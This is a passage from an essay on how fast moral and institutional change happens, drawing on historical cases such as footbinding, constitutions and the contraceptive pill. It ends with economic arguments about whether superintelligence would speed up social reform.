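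Then sugar companies expanded across the island. Sugarcane took five times as many days of women's labour as rice on the same area of land, so families lost more work when a woman couldn't walk far. By 1915, 63 percent of women who had ever had bound feet had unbound them, and by 1920 the share with bound feet had fallen from 68 percent to 11. Unbinding was more common in townships where farmers switched more land to cane. Cheng and colleagues tested whether cane was the cause by using the location of railways that carried only cane, and found a strong effect. Comparing townships can't show how much of the fall across the island was due to sugar, though, because the government's campaign reached everywhere.

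Cheng and colleagues also found support for the marriage explanation. Women of the Hakka minority did not bind their feet, and Hakka men did not look for brides with bound feet. Where more Hakka lived nearby, fewer Hoklo women had bound feet. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, similarly conclude that competition for husbands encouraged the custom and that a higher value of women's labour discouraged it.

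The two explanations are compatible. Better wages for women who could walk lowered families' thresholds for giving up footbinding, and a pledge let them stop together. rosehadshar spent a week studying the secondary literature and concluded that the campaign probably ended footbinding years or decades earlier in the cities, but that economic change would have ended it in the first half of the twentieth century anyway. If so, good organisation spared up to a generation of girls in some places from having their feet bound.

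Mackie suggested that pledges would also work against female genital cutting in Africa, which one educated Sudanese observer had expected to take up to 300 years to end. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal who had never heard of his article had invented the same method, and he reports that it succeeded in Malicounda and was spreading to other villages. This supports the idea that coordination was part of the problem, but the evidence comes from only a few villages, and cutting is practised in two dozen countries.

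### How large a minority does it take?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the threshold idea on 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They gained money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

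In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the other players adopted the new name, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

This game included only the first cause of delay, that nobody gains by changing alone. The players had no attachment to the old name, and nobody profited from it or had the power to forbid the new one. The confederates did not risk losing jobs or friends by holding out. Centola and colleagues say that 25 percent is not a universal figure. In their model, the necessary minority grows when people have longer memories, although it stays well below half. It grows only slightly when people have a slight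 bias towards the established custom, but a slaveholder's fortune or a believer's faith is a much stronger reason to resist change.

The figure is also a share of the people one actually deals with. The largest Chinese society against footbinding had 300,000 members in a country of about 400 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent. That was too few to tip China as a whole, but its members may well have made up a quarter of some local marriage markets, and those markets could then have influenced neighbouring ones.

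### What sudden breaks have in common

Some societies have replaced most of their formal rules within a few years. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, and in 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun's government in the emperor's name. By 1876 the new government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and ended the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. The samurai who led these reforms abolished their own class's privileges mainly because they feared that Western powers would otherwise dominate Japan as they were dominating China. Other samurai resisted, and the government had to defeat them in a war in 1877.

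Elkins and colleagues describe the constitution that followed in 1889 as a defensive measure to strengthen authoritarian rule against demands for more democracy. Japan's next great change came from outside, after its defeat in 1945, when American officials drafted a constitution in about a week that reduced the emperor to a symbol and gave women equal rights. It has lasted for generations, which counts against Roland's warning about copied rules. But Japan had held parliamentary elections since 1890, so the new rules could build on existing institutions.

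Foreign occupation often leaves the existing constitution in place. Elkins and colleagues identified 89 occupations since 1789 and linked only 42 to a new constitution. Famous successes such as Japan and West Germany are therefore a misleading sample.

The communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989 without an invasion. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) summarises how Timur Kuran and Susanne Lohmann applied thresholds to these events. People under a dictatorship hide their opinions, so nobody knows how many others are discontented. When a few bold people protest, they reveal some of this discontent and encourage slightly less bold people to join them, who then encourage others. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October, and when the police did not shoot, about 120,000 marched a week later. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also made clear that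 he would not send troops to save these governments, which made protest safer for everyone at once.

This account is plausible but hard to test, because nobody had measured East Germans' thresholds beforehand and a suitable set of thresholds can explain any outcome afterwards. In June 1989, the Chinese government crushed huge protests in Beijing. The most obvious difference from East Germany is that the Chinese army was willing to shoot, which has more to do with power than with the distribution of people's thresholds.

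In all these cases, the people who could have blocked reform either lost their power or came to fear the old order more than the new one. Japan's reformers acted under threat, the occupiers of 1945 had removed the old governments by force, and the rulers of 1989 had lost Soviet protection. China's imperial court likewise issued its edict against footbinding in 1902, just after foreign armies had defeated it in the Boxer Rebellion. Reformers also didn't have to invent much, since they could use existing institutions. Japan's constitution of 1889 borrowed heavily from Prussia's, and East Germany took over West Germany's.

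Defeat and collapse do not guarantee that change will go in a particular direction. Roland gives the example of Russia in 1917, where a small, organised group with a firm worldview seized power in the confusion after military failure. The result depends on who is ready to act, as it did for the British abolitionists.

Many old attitudes and customs survived under the new rules. In surveys by American occupation officials in 1945 and 1946, nearly half of the Germans questioned said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. Japan's postwar law lets a married couple take either partner's surname, but about 95 percent have continued to take the husband's. The German surveys after 1990 showed that people who had grown up under communism still expected more from the state decades after communism ended.

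### How long do constitutions last?

Drafters usually make constitutions hard to change, though Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire after nineteen years so that no generation could bind the next. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) reports in its conclusion that nineteen years is also the predicted life expectancy of national constitutions since 1789. At that rate, a typical country would go through about ten constitutions in two centuries.

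Estimates of how long constitutions last depend on the method. In their 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues gave a mean of 17 years and estimated that only 19 percent of constitutions survive to the age of 50. The average is 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones later calculated an average of 43 years for Western Europe and North America.

A new constitution does not necessarily change how a country is governed. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian throughout. Chile, by contrast, returned to democracy under the constitution of its dictator Augusto Pinochet, though with many amendments. New constitutions also keep much of what was in the old ones. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features, such as which institutions they set up,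 and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced.

Officials and citizens take much longer to start following a constitution than drafters take to write it, so drafting speed isn't what limits political change. The Americans in Tokyo wrote one in a week, and the Dominicans wrote a new one every five or six years.

### Which delays come from conflict?

*Institutional Changes*, a survey of economic theories, contrasts theories in which institutions are rules imposed on people, which coalitions fight to promote or block, with theories in which institutions are shared beliefs. The distinction helps to sort the causes of delay, because a shared belief can change as soon as people learn what others think, while a coalition may fully understand a reform and still oppose it.

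When nobody gains by changing alone, what people mainly lack is coordination. They need to know how many others are willing to switch, and they need a way to promise to switch together. Even if they manage this, some people may lose from the change. In China, bound feet were a sign of a good family, so the families with the highest standing had something to lose when footbinding ended.

When people who benefit from an institution block change, the obstacle is a conflict of interest. More knowledge can make the conflict worse, because those people may see more clearly what they stand to lose. Such conflicts sometimes end in a bargain, as when Britain paid its slaveholders, and somebody has to work out the terms. But Pitt offered the borough owners money in 1785 and still lost. Working out terms helps only if the people who can refuse would rather have the payment than keep what they have.

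Rules depend on other rules and customs, which hinders reform largely by making its effects hard to predict. Roland says that we know too little about how laws and customs interact to be confident that a reform will work in a given country, so he favours trying it on a small scale first. China did this when it broke up collective farms in some provinces before the rest. Such trials take time, however, because nobody can see the effects of a new landholding system until several harvests have come in. Some customs that undermine a law also serve somebody's interest. Untouchability, for example, has survived its abolition partly because higher castes gain from it.

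Some fixed schedules exist only for convenience, and a legislature that meets once a year could agree to meet more often. Others are terms on which people with opposed interests agreed to share a government, and those who asked for the delay will resist any attempt to shorten it. In 1787 the delegates from South Carolina and Georgia knew what a ban on importing slaves would do, so they insisted on a clause that postponed it for twenty years.

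## Do changes in technology and wealth pull values along?

In Taiwan, the spread of sugarcane seems to have led women to unbind their feet after ten years of moral campaigning had failed to. If moral change usually follows changes in how people make a living, faster technology should bring faster moral change. If values mostly change independently of technology, technology could advance enormously in a century and leave customs about where they would have been anyway. Values might also follow technology after a delay, in which case how soon they change would depend on whether the delay shrinks when technology speeds up.

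### How energy might shape values

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, argues that values closely follow technology and wealth in the long run. He divides history into three stages by how people got their energy: foraging, farming and fossil fuels. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) describes Morris's view that people became less tolerant of violence at each stage, while their tolerance of economic, political and sexual hierarchy rose with farming and fell again with fossil fuels.

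Morris explained why in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (2022). Each source of energy makes some ways of organising a society work better than others. Foragers are always on the move and have little to spare, so a band that tried to support a king like Louis XIV would fail. Farming societies need roads and irrigation, and rich landowners need more labour than they can supply themselves. Early farms produced too little surplus to pay wages that would attract free workers, so landowners forced people to work, and almost everyone came to think this was right. Aristotle considered slavery natural. Once countries had coal and factories, they did better by letting more people own property, take jobs and vote. In Morris's account, people went from seeing slavery as natural to finding it unthinkable within about two centuries.

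This process works even if nobody understands it. People copy what seems to succeed, and societies with unsuitable values lose out to their neighbours. According to Pitetti (2017, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*), Morris expects this competition for survival to lead nearly all farming societies to the same values.

Morris's slogan is that "each age gets the thought it needs", which a review in The Humanist calls a tautology. The criticism is fair unless we can tell what an age needs without looking at what its people thought. Morris says that industrialisation produced two rival ideas of how to run a high-energy society. One let ordinary people make decisions, and the other, which the Soviets and Nazis tried, centralised everything. Someone applying his theory in 1940 would have struggled to say which one better suited a society run on coal and oil. Slavery in the American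 South is also awkward for his theory, because it expanded in the nineteenth century to supply cotton to steam-powered mills.

Morris also has only three stages to compare, and he concedes that the correlations, though very strong, leave a lot of room to argue about causes. But if he is right, a new source of energy can overturn a society's central values within two centuries, though not necessarily for the better. He thinks the present revolution in energy is very likely to make democratic and open values less useful than they have been. His theory also implies that values would stabilize if technology ever stopped advancing.

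### Does wealth make countries more alike?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected values to follow material conditions for a different reason. He argued that wealth makes people feel safe, and that people who grow up in poverty or danger tend to value obedience and conformity, while those who grow up taking survival for granted care more about freedom and self-expression. His colleague Christian Welzel argued that valuing freedom and self-expression then leads people to demand democracy. Their work is the best-known modern version of modernisation theory, the view that economic development changes culture in a predictable direction.

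Their evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in dozens of countries since 1981. *Exploring the Unknown* reports that two dimensions account for over half of the differences between countries on more than twenty questions, on topics from politics to sexual behaviour. One of them runs from traditional to secular values. The same two dimensions appeared when researchers added 23 countries. We would expect this if something general, such as wealth, influenced many separate opinions, though it doesn't show that wealth is the cause.

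Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, studied 65 societies with three-quarters of the world's population. People in more developed countries were more tolerant, trusting and interested in taking part in politics. But a country's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still influenced its values, whatever its level of development. Members of different religions in the same country differed much less in their values than people in different countries did. Inglehart and Baker conclude that schools and mass media pass these national cultures on to everyone.

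This finding counts against the idea that all rich countries will become alike, but it says little about how fast they change. Suppose that a country's score on tolerance is

score = h + b × log(income)

where h stands for its heritage and b for the effect of wealth. Two equally rich countries with different values of h will never agree, yet each doubling of income moves both of them by the same amount. Heritage would then affect where a country starts without slowing it down at all.

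A more serious problem for modernisation theory is that growing richer seems to affect values differently in different regions. Across the 76 countries that the World Values Survey has polled more than once, national averages moved further apart between 1981 and 2022 on 27 of 40 questions about values. The gap widened most on whether homosexuality is justifiable. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. Income still predicts which countries hold similar values, but growing richer has moved Western countries further towards tolerance than it has most other countries.

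Canada and Hong Kong both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30, but acceptance rose by about half in each place, so they changed at about the same proportional rate. Some apparent divergence may therefore come from societies changing at similar rates from different starting points. Different starting points can't explain Pakistan and Australia, which moved in opposite directions.

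Some countries may also not have been rich long enough for their values to change. If values depend on security in childhood, sudden wealth doesn't change the values of people who have already grown up. Suppose a poor country becomes rich overnight, and that adults live for 60 years after turning 18. The first people with a secure childhood reach adulthood 18 years later. People with secure childhoods make up half of all adults after 48 years and all of them after 78. Getting rich faster cannot shorten this wait, but the wait still fits easily within a century.

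### What the contraceptive pill changed

Comparisons between countries are weak evidence about causes because countries differ in many ways. The contraceptive pill allows a better test, since young American women gained access to it at different times depending on where they lived.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill in 1960. By 1965, 41 percent of married women under 30 who used any contraception were taking it. Most young single women had to wait, because until the late 1960s no state allowed a doctor to prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and the age of majority was usually 21. By 1972 most states had lowered it to 18, and many also let younger "mature minors" decide for themselves.

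Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used these legal changes to estimate the pill's effect on early marriage. Among 60,714 female college graduates born between 1935 and 1957, they compared those whose state had opened access by the time they were 18 with those of the same age from other states. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends and each state's own trend. Access by 18 lowered the share who married before 23 by 2.1 percentage points, and access by 17 lowered it by 3.2. That share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so the new laws account for 24 to 37 percent of the fall.

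Feminism could have produced the same pattern if the most feminist states had changed their laws first. But the states that changed their laws early included Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas as well as California. Goldin and Katz say that legislators were mostly responding to a feeling, partly due to the Vietnam War, that young people had earned more rights.

The pill also made long professional training less risky, because a woman could begin it without giving up sex or risking pregnancy. As more people put off marriage, those who waited had more potential partners, so even women who never took the pill could benefit. Women made up 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980.

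The share of college-educated women who worked as lawyers, doctors or dentists rose by 1.7 percentage points between 1970 and 1990. Goldin and Katz estimate that access to the pill explains 1.2 to 1.6 points of that rise, which seems too much. Their estimate compares women born in different years across the country, so it could easily include the effects of feminism and new laws against discrimination. The economist Caitlin Myers re-examined the state laws in 2017 and found that legal abortion had delayed marriage and motherhood, while access to the pill had made little difference. If she is right, changes in the law affected women's lives more than the pill did.

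College women also came to want fewer children. In 1963, 80 percent of non-Catholic college women wanted at least three. In a survey of college women ten years later, only 29 percent did. The surveys weren't identical, but that can hardly account for a 51-point gap. Most of the 1963 students had started families by 1973, so the change was largely between one group of young women and the next. The professions took longer to change because older lawyers and doctors stayed in their jobs. Women were 5 percent of lawyers and judges in 1970, 14 percent in 1980 and only 30 percent in 2000.

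### How the plough still affects women's work

The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that the plough had shaped beliefs about women. A hoe is light, and a woman can put it down to look after a child. Ploughing takes grip and upper-body strength, and often a large animal to pull the plough, so men did most of it. Where people farmed with ploughs, women worked mainly at home, and in time people came to believe that women belonged there.

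Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this by linking records of 1,265 ethnic groups to the languages people speak today. They could then estimate the share of each country's population whose ancestors used the plough. On average, about 51 percent of women were in the labour force in 2000. Among countries with similar incomes and early histories, women's participation was 12.4 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had.

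Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To rule this out, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops could grow on each group's ancestral land, since ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. When they used only the differences in plough use due to crops, the estimated effect of the plough grew to 21.6 points. But women whose ancestors came from land suited to sorghum and millet were far more likely to work, even though such land made no clear difference to whether people ploughed. Crops must therefore have affected women's work in some other way too, so the 21.6 points are probably not all due to the plough.

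Morgan Kelly's objection that neighbouring places are not independent evidence also applies here, because nearly all of Europe used the plough and most of sub-Saharan Africa did not. Alesina and colleagues partly answer this by finding the same pattern across districts and ethnic groups within countries.

Their best evidence is about women born in the United States to immigrant parents. These women lived under the same laws and in the same job markets, but those whose parents came from plough societies were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. That is about a third of the difference between countries, so some of the old norm survived the move, though apparently much of it was lost. The comparison is imperfect because emigrants are not typical of the country they leave.

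The plough study supports both sides of the argument. A technology seems to have changed what people believed about women, and some of that belief remains in countries where few people still farm. Wealth partly hides this influence, because countries with a history of ploughing tend to be richer and richer countries elect more women. In a simple comparison of countries, the plough's effect on the share of women in parliament is too small to be sure of. Among countries with the same income, the effect roughly doubles, to a reduction of about 5 percentage points.

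### Three routes from technology to values

Technology can change values by giving people new options, making them more secure, or shifting power from one group to another. These routes differ in how much they depend on a new generation.

| Route | Example | Does it need a new generation? |
|---|---|---|
| New options | The pill | Not for adults who can use the option at once, but often for careers and other lifelong choices |
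| Greater security | Rising incomes in Inglehart's theory | Yes, because childhood conditions matter most |
| Shifts in power | British manufacturers and the campaign against slavery | Not for laws, but often for private beliefs |

New options can change behavior quickly because people can use them without first revising their values. A married woman in 1962 could take the pill while still believing that a wife's place was at home. Her daughter, who grew up with the pill available, might see less reason to believe that.

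A shift in power can also change the law before most people have changed their minds, as happened in Japan within a decade under threat from Western powers. The shift was slower in Britain, where manufacturers gained political influence only after decades of industrial growth. Morris's theory relies heavily on such shifts, since he expects societies that use energy poorly to fall behind or lose wars. But power can just as well pass to people who want to undo a reform.

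### Is cultural lag a fixed number of years?

William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that technology usually changes first, and the customs and laws that depend on it adjust later. He called delays like the one in American accident law "cultural lag."

A model by three researchers at Google DeepMind helps to show what such a lag would mean if technology sped up. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), E stands for the values that would best suit present conditions and V for the values people actually hold. Without the parts of the model that deal with AI and social influence, people close a fixed fraction w of the gap in each unit of time:

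dV/dt = w(E − V)

If conditions change at a steady speed v, the gap settles at v/w. The lag is the gap divided by the speed, or 1/w. If w is 5 percent a year, values stay 20 years out of date. If technology moves twice as fast, the gap doubles and values end up changing twice as fast, but the lag is still 20 years.

In this model, a fixed lag delays a speedup in moral change but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the pace of technology doubles and the lag is 20 years. After a century, society will have gone through about 180 years' worth of ordinary moral change, 80 more than it otherwise would have. That is slightly below the threshold for a large difference, which is an extra century's worth of change. After two centuries, society will be 180 years ahead, well over the threshold.

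Tomašev and colleagues designed the model to study AI assistants that learn a user's past values and pull her back towards them. With the default settings, such an assistant increases the lag from 20 time steps to 40. But these figures come from a simulation, and the lag is fixed because the researchers assumed that people adapt faster when the gap is larger.

That assumption may be wrong. If a change in values depends on cohort replacement, it can go no faster than generations turn over, however badly the old values fit new conditions. Once values are changing that fast, faster technological change only makes the lag longer. But the lag could shrink if it causes a crisis that forces people to act, as in Roland's comparison with an earthquake.

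No good measurements show which of these is closest to the truth. In Morris's history, large slaveholding societies appeared thousands of years after farming began, whereas most countries abolished slavery within two centuries of the Industrial Revolution. The lag may have become shorter, or values may have followed farming just as closely, since early farming itself spread and improved very slowly. Hong Kong is still less tolerant than Canada at the same income, which could reflect either a limit on how fast values can change or a lasting difference in heritage.

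The history of the pill makes a fixed lag look unlikely even for a single invention. Married women adopted it within five years, while most young single women waited about ten for the law to change. States lowered the age of majority largely for reasons unrelated to contraception, so if chemists had produced the pill in 1950, young single women might still have had to wait until about 1970, a lag of twenty years.

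## Would superintelligence remove the causes of delay?

In the 1960s, young single women had to wait for the pill because of the law, even after chemists had developed it. A superintelligence could probably have developed the pill sooner. People who expect superintelligence to speed up social change think it could also have shortened the legal delay, while those who expect it to make little difference doubt this.

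### A century of technology in a decade

The most detailed case for compression, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, starts with research. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year a given amount of computing power can run about ten times as many equally capable systems as the year before, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. They think AI will probably match the research effort of all human scientists within two decades. Total research effort would then grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

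MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce the progress that would normally take a century. A tenfold rise isn't enough, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Effort that grows by 4 percent a year rises about fifty-fold in a century, and doing that century's work in ten years takes another tenfold increase, or about 500-fold in total.

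In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs larger and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human effort, which multiplies it about ten million times in total.

Research also requires experiments, equipment and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which their conservative scenario exceeds a thousand times over. But the size of this allowance is a guess. If an experiment takes twenty years and nothing can replace it, extra thinking won't shorten the wait. They reply that AI could design much better experiments, get more out of old data and use simulations, and that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even while progress in particle physics depends on building a new accelerator.

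AI could produce a century of progress in a decade without improving itself ever faster, though such self-improvement would speed progress further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI would improve itself ever faster only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9 percent and think it has been rising. They also warn that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if it met the technical conditions.

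### If technology speeds up and people do not

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the events of 1925 to 2025 all happened in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty new states form within a year as the European empires break up. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a twenty-four-hour limit would have led them to a different and much riskier course.

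MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect every process to speed up equally, because people cannot think, learn or talk to one another ten times as fast. If every process did, history would follow the same course in less time. They suggest imagining instead that the century kept its normal length and technology, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have just as many new weapons and machines to deal with, but a tenth of the time to think about them.

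This second version matters more for moral change. The first version compresses everything on the list of events from 1925 to 2025, including feminism and decolonisation as well as the transistor. But the argument about research effort is a reason to expect only the transistor to come sooner. It applies to moral change only to the extent that values follow technology or a shortage of ideas holds up reform. Ideas might well come faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in subjects that people can advance by reasoning alone, and moral philosophy is largely such a subject. But the Germantown Quakers had a sound argument against slavery in 1688, and the obstacle for the next century was how other people responded to it.

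MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI-run companies might soon replace companies run by people, but that government would probably change more slowly because of privacy and purchasing rules and doubts about giving machines political power. His interviewer asked whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill thought this was possible but unlikely to make Congress nearly fast enough, and he agreed that getting members to adopt the new schedule would take too long.

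He also pointed out that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years. Some moral questions have the same difficulty. If a country changes how it raises or educates children, it has to wait until they grow up to see what kind of adults they become.

### Amodei's five limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers a way to work out which kinds of progress AI would speed up most. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He thinks the effect of such systems would fall somewhere between transforming the world in days and adding very little.

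Amodei's framework borrows from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help once it runs out of planes. Amodei proposes applying the same reasoning to intelligence, by asking how much a task would gain from more of it and what would run short once it was plentiful. He lists five limiting factors. The last column of the table extends his list to social reform.

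| Limiting factor | Example from Amodei | Equivalent in social reform |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Children take 18 years to become adults |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without a bigger accelerator | Nobody has yet lived under the proposed rule |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead | Laws and customs interact in unexpected ways |
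| Constraints from humans | Rules on drug trials, habits, governments | Vetoes, referendums, voters who dislike the reform |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Hardly any |

Amodei is most confident about biology. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of its progress, and that scientists could often have made them much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, so biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

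He expects drug regulation to delay this only modestly, because regulators move faster when a treatment plainly works, as when they approved the first Covid vaccines in nine months. This is a fair point about institutions, since it shows that some of their slowness is a choice. But those regulators were judging whether a vaccine worked, and nearly everybody wanted the pandemic to end. A parliament deciding whether landowners should lose their land would face opposition from the landowners.

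Amodei observes that people eventually adopt most new technology when they can choose it individually, while the technologies that have been held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Married American women could choose the pill individually and took it up within five years, but Swiss women could not get the vote that way. Most institutional reforms are collective decisions, so his own distinction suggests that AI will help them less than it helps medicine.

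He is therefore much less confident about government. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance democracy and peace as he expects it to advance health, because it can help both sides of a conflict and is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that democracies will gain a lead in AI and use it to spread free information, and that AI will make courts fairer and help citizens find common ground, but he calls these ideas vague and possibly utopian. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems were mature enough for the power of AI.

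Amodei's human constraints differ from his others, such as the slow growth of cell cultures, because they depend on what people want. They include laws and the wishes of other people, which he says a well-designed AI would not want to override. So a superintelligence that could push a reform through might refuse to, or its owners might forbid it, and part of the delay would remain.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who is optimistic about the technology itself, agreed with much of the essay. But his reply on Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, argues that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions limit progress more than Amodei thinks. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) gives more detailed reasons. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress will be limited by how many drugs the regulator can approve. Much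 of the economy consists of government or government-subsidised organisations, which he expects to be slow to use AI well. He also expects people to soon become the weakest members of teams that include AI, so that most of the extra intelligence is wasted on them.

Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, a view he still held in June 2026, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He points out that even this would make the world very different after a few decades. After a century, people would be about 63 percent richer than they would have been at 2 percent growth, but they would have reached that income only 25 years sooner. After two centuries, they would be about 49 years ahead. So even if values changed at the same pace as wealth, Cowen's forecast would imply much less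 than an extra century of social change.

His guess is hard to apply to superintelligence, though. He argues from how slowly organisations adopted earlier inventions such as electricity, which arguably took them up to forty years. Electricity could not reorganise a factory by itself or start a rival one. An AI system that could do both would put slow organisations under pressure that no earlier technology created. A faculty senate would feel little of this pressure unless students stopped wanting the university's degrees.

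### How one slow step limits the whole reform

Amodei and Cowen disagree mainly about how long the slow steps will stay slow. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a reform consists of steps that happen one after another, and that step i normally takes Tᵢ years. If superintelligence makes that step sᵢ times as fast, the whole reform takes

T₁/s₁ + T₂/s₂ + … + Tₙ/sₙ

years. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster part can speed up a whole program.

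An imaginary reform needs 20 years of argument, 10 years of lawmaking and 30 years of cohort replacement, or 60 years in all. In this example, superintelligence makes the argument ten times as fast and the lawmaking twice as fast. The table shows the result under different assumptions about cohort replacement. None of the figures are estimates for a real reform.

| Case | Argument | Lawmaking | Change in opinion | Total |
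|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without superintelligence | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 years |
| Opinion still waits for new generations | 2 | 5 | 30 | 37 years |
| The same, but people live to about 150 | 2 | 5 | 65 | 72 years |
| People change their minds within ten years | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 years |

In the second row, making one step ten times as fast and another twice as fast makes the whole reform only 1.6 times as fast. Even if argument and lawmaking took no time, the reform would still take 30 years, so speeding up those two steps could at most double its speed. Making the system that does the arguing more intelligent would save at most another two years, while getting adults to change their minds within ten years would save twenty.

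The third row combines Amodei's forecast that medicine may double the human lifespan to 150 with the earlier calculation of how longer lives delay cohort replacement. A superintelligence that sped up argument and lawmaking but also kept everyone alive could therefore slow this reform overall. That result depends on adults rarely changing their minds. Amodei suggests, when discussing severe mental conditions, that it may be possible to return an adult brain to a more changeable state. Treating people for settled opinions would go much further, and most people would presumably object.

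The last row, in which opinions change in ten years, has some precedent in Swiss men's votes on women's suffrage and in American opinion on marijuana. These were exceptions, and whether AI could make such fast change common depends on how well it can persuade people.

A pace of 1.6 times normal gives 62 extra years of ordinary change after one century and 124 after two. It therefore takes more than one century but less than two to make a large difference, defined earlier as an extra century's worth of change. At 3.5 times normal, the pace in the last row, society would pass that threshold after about 40 years. All this assumes that the example is typical of reforms in general, but it shows that a speed-up too small to matter much within one lifetime can matter a great deal over two centuries.

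The formula also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If opinion starts to shift while the argument continues, the 20 years of argument and 30 years of cohort replacement overlap, and the reform takes 40 years without superintelligence. Superintelligence shortens that only to 35, because finishing the argument sooner barely shortens the wait for a new generation.

### Growth models with weak links

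Aghion, Jones and Jones study the same problem across the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from William Baumol's observation that sectors whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while spending moves to sectors that are hard to improve. They conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what we do well. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

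Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the hard parts "weak links". Suppose that AI could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and that people now spend a share s of national income on those tasks. Total output would then be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and output stays finite. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti take the mental work that AI could do to be about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, doing all of it for nothing would raise output by a little under a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple, so the pessimism depends heavily on a number that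 is hard to measure.

Those calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, which allow more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth would continue until it hit some limit outside the model.

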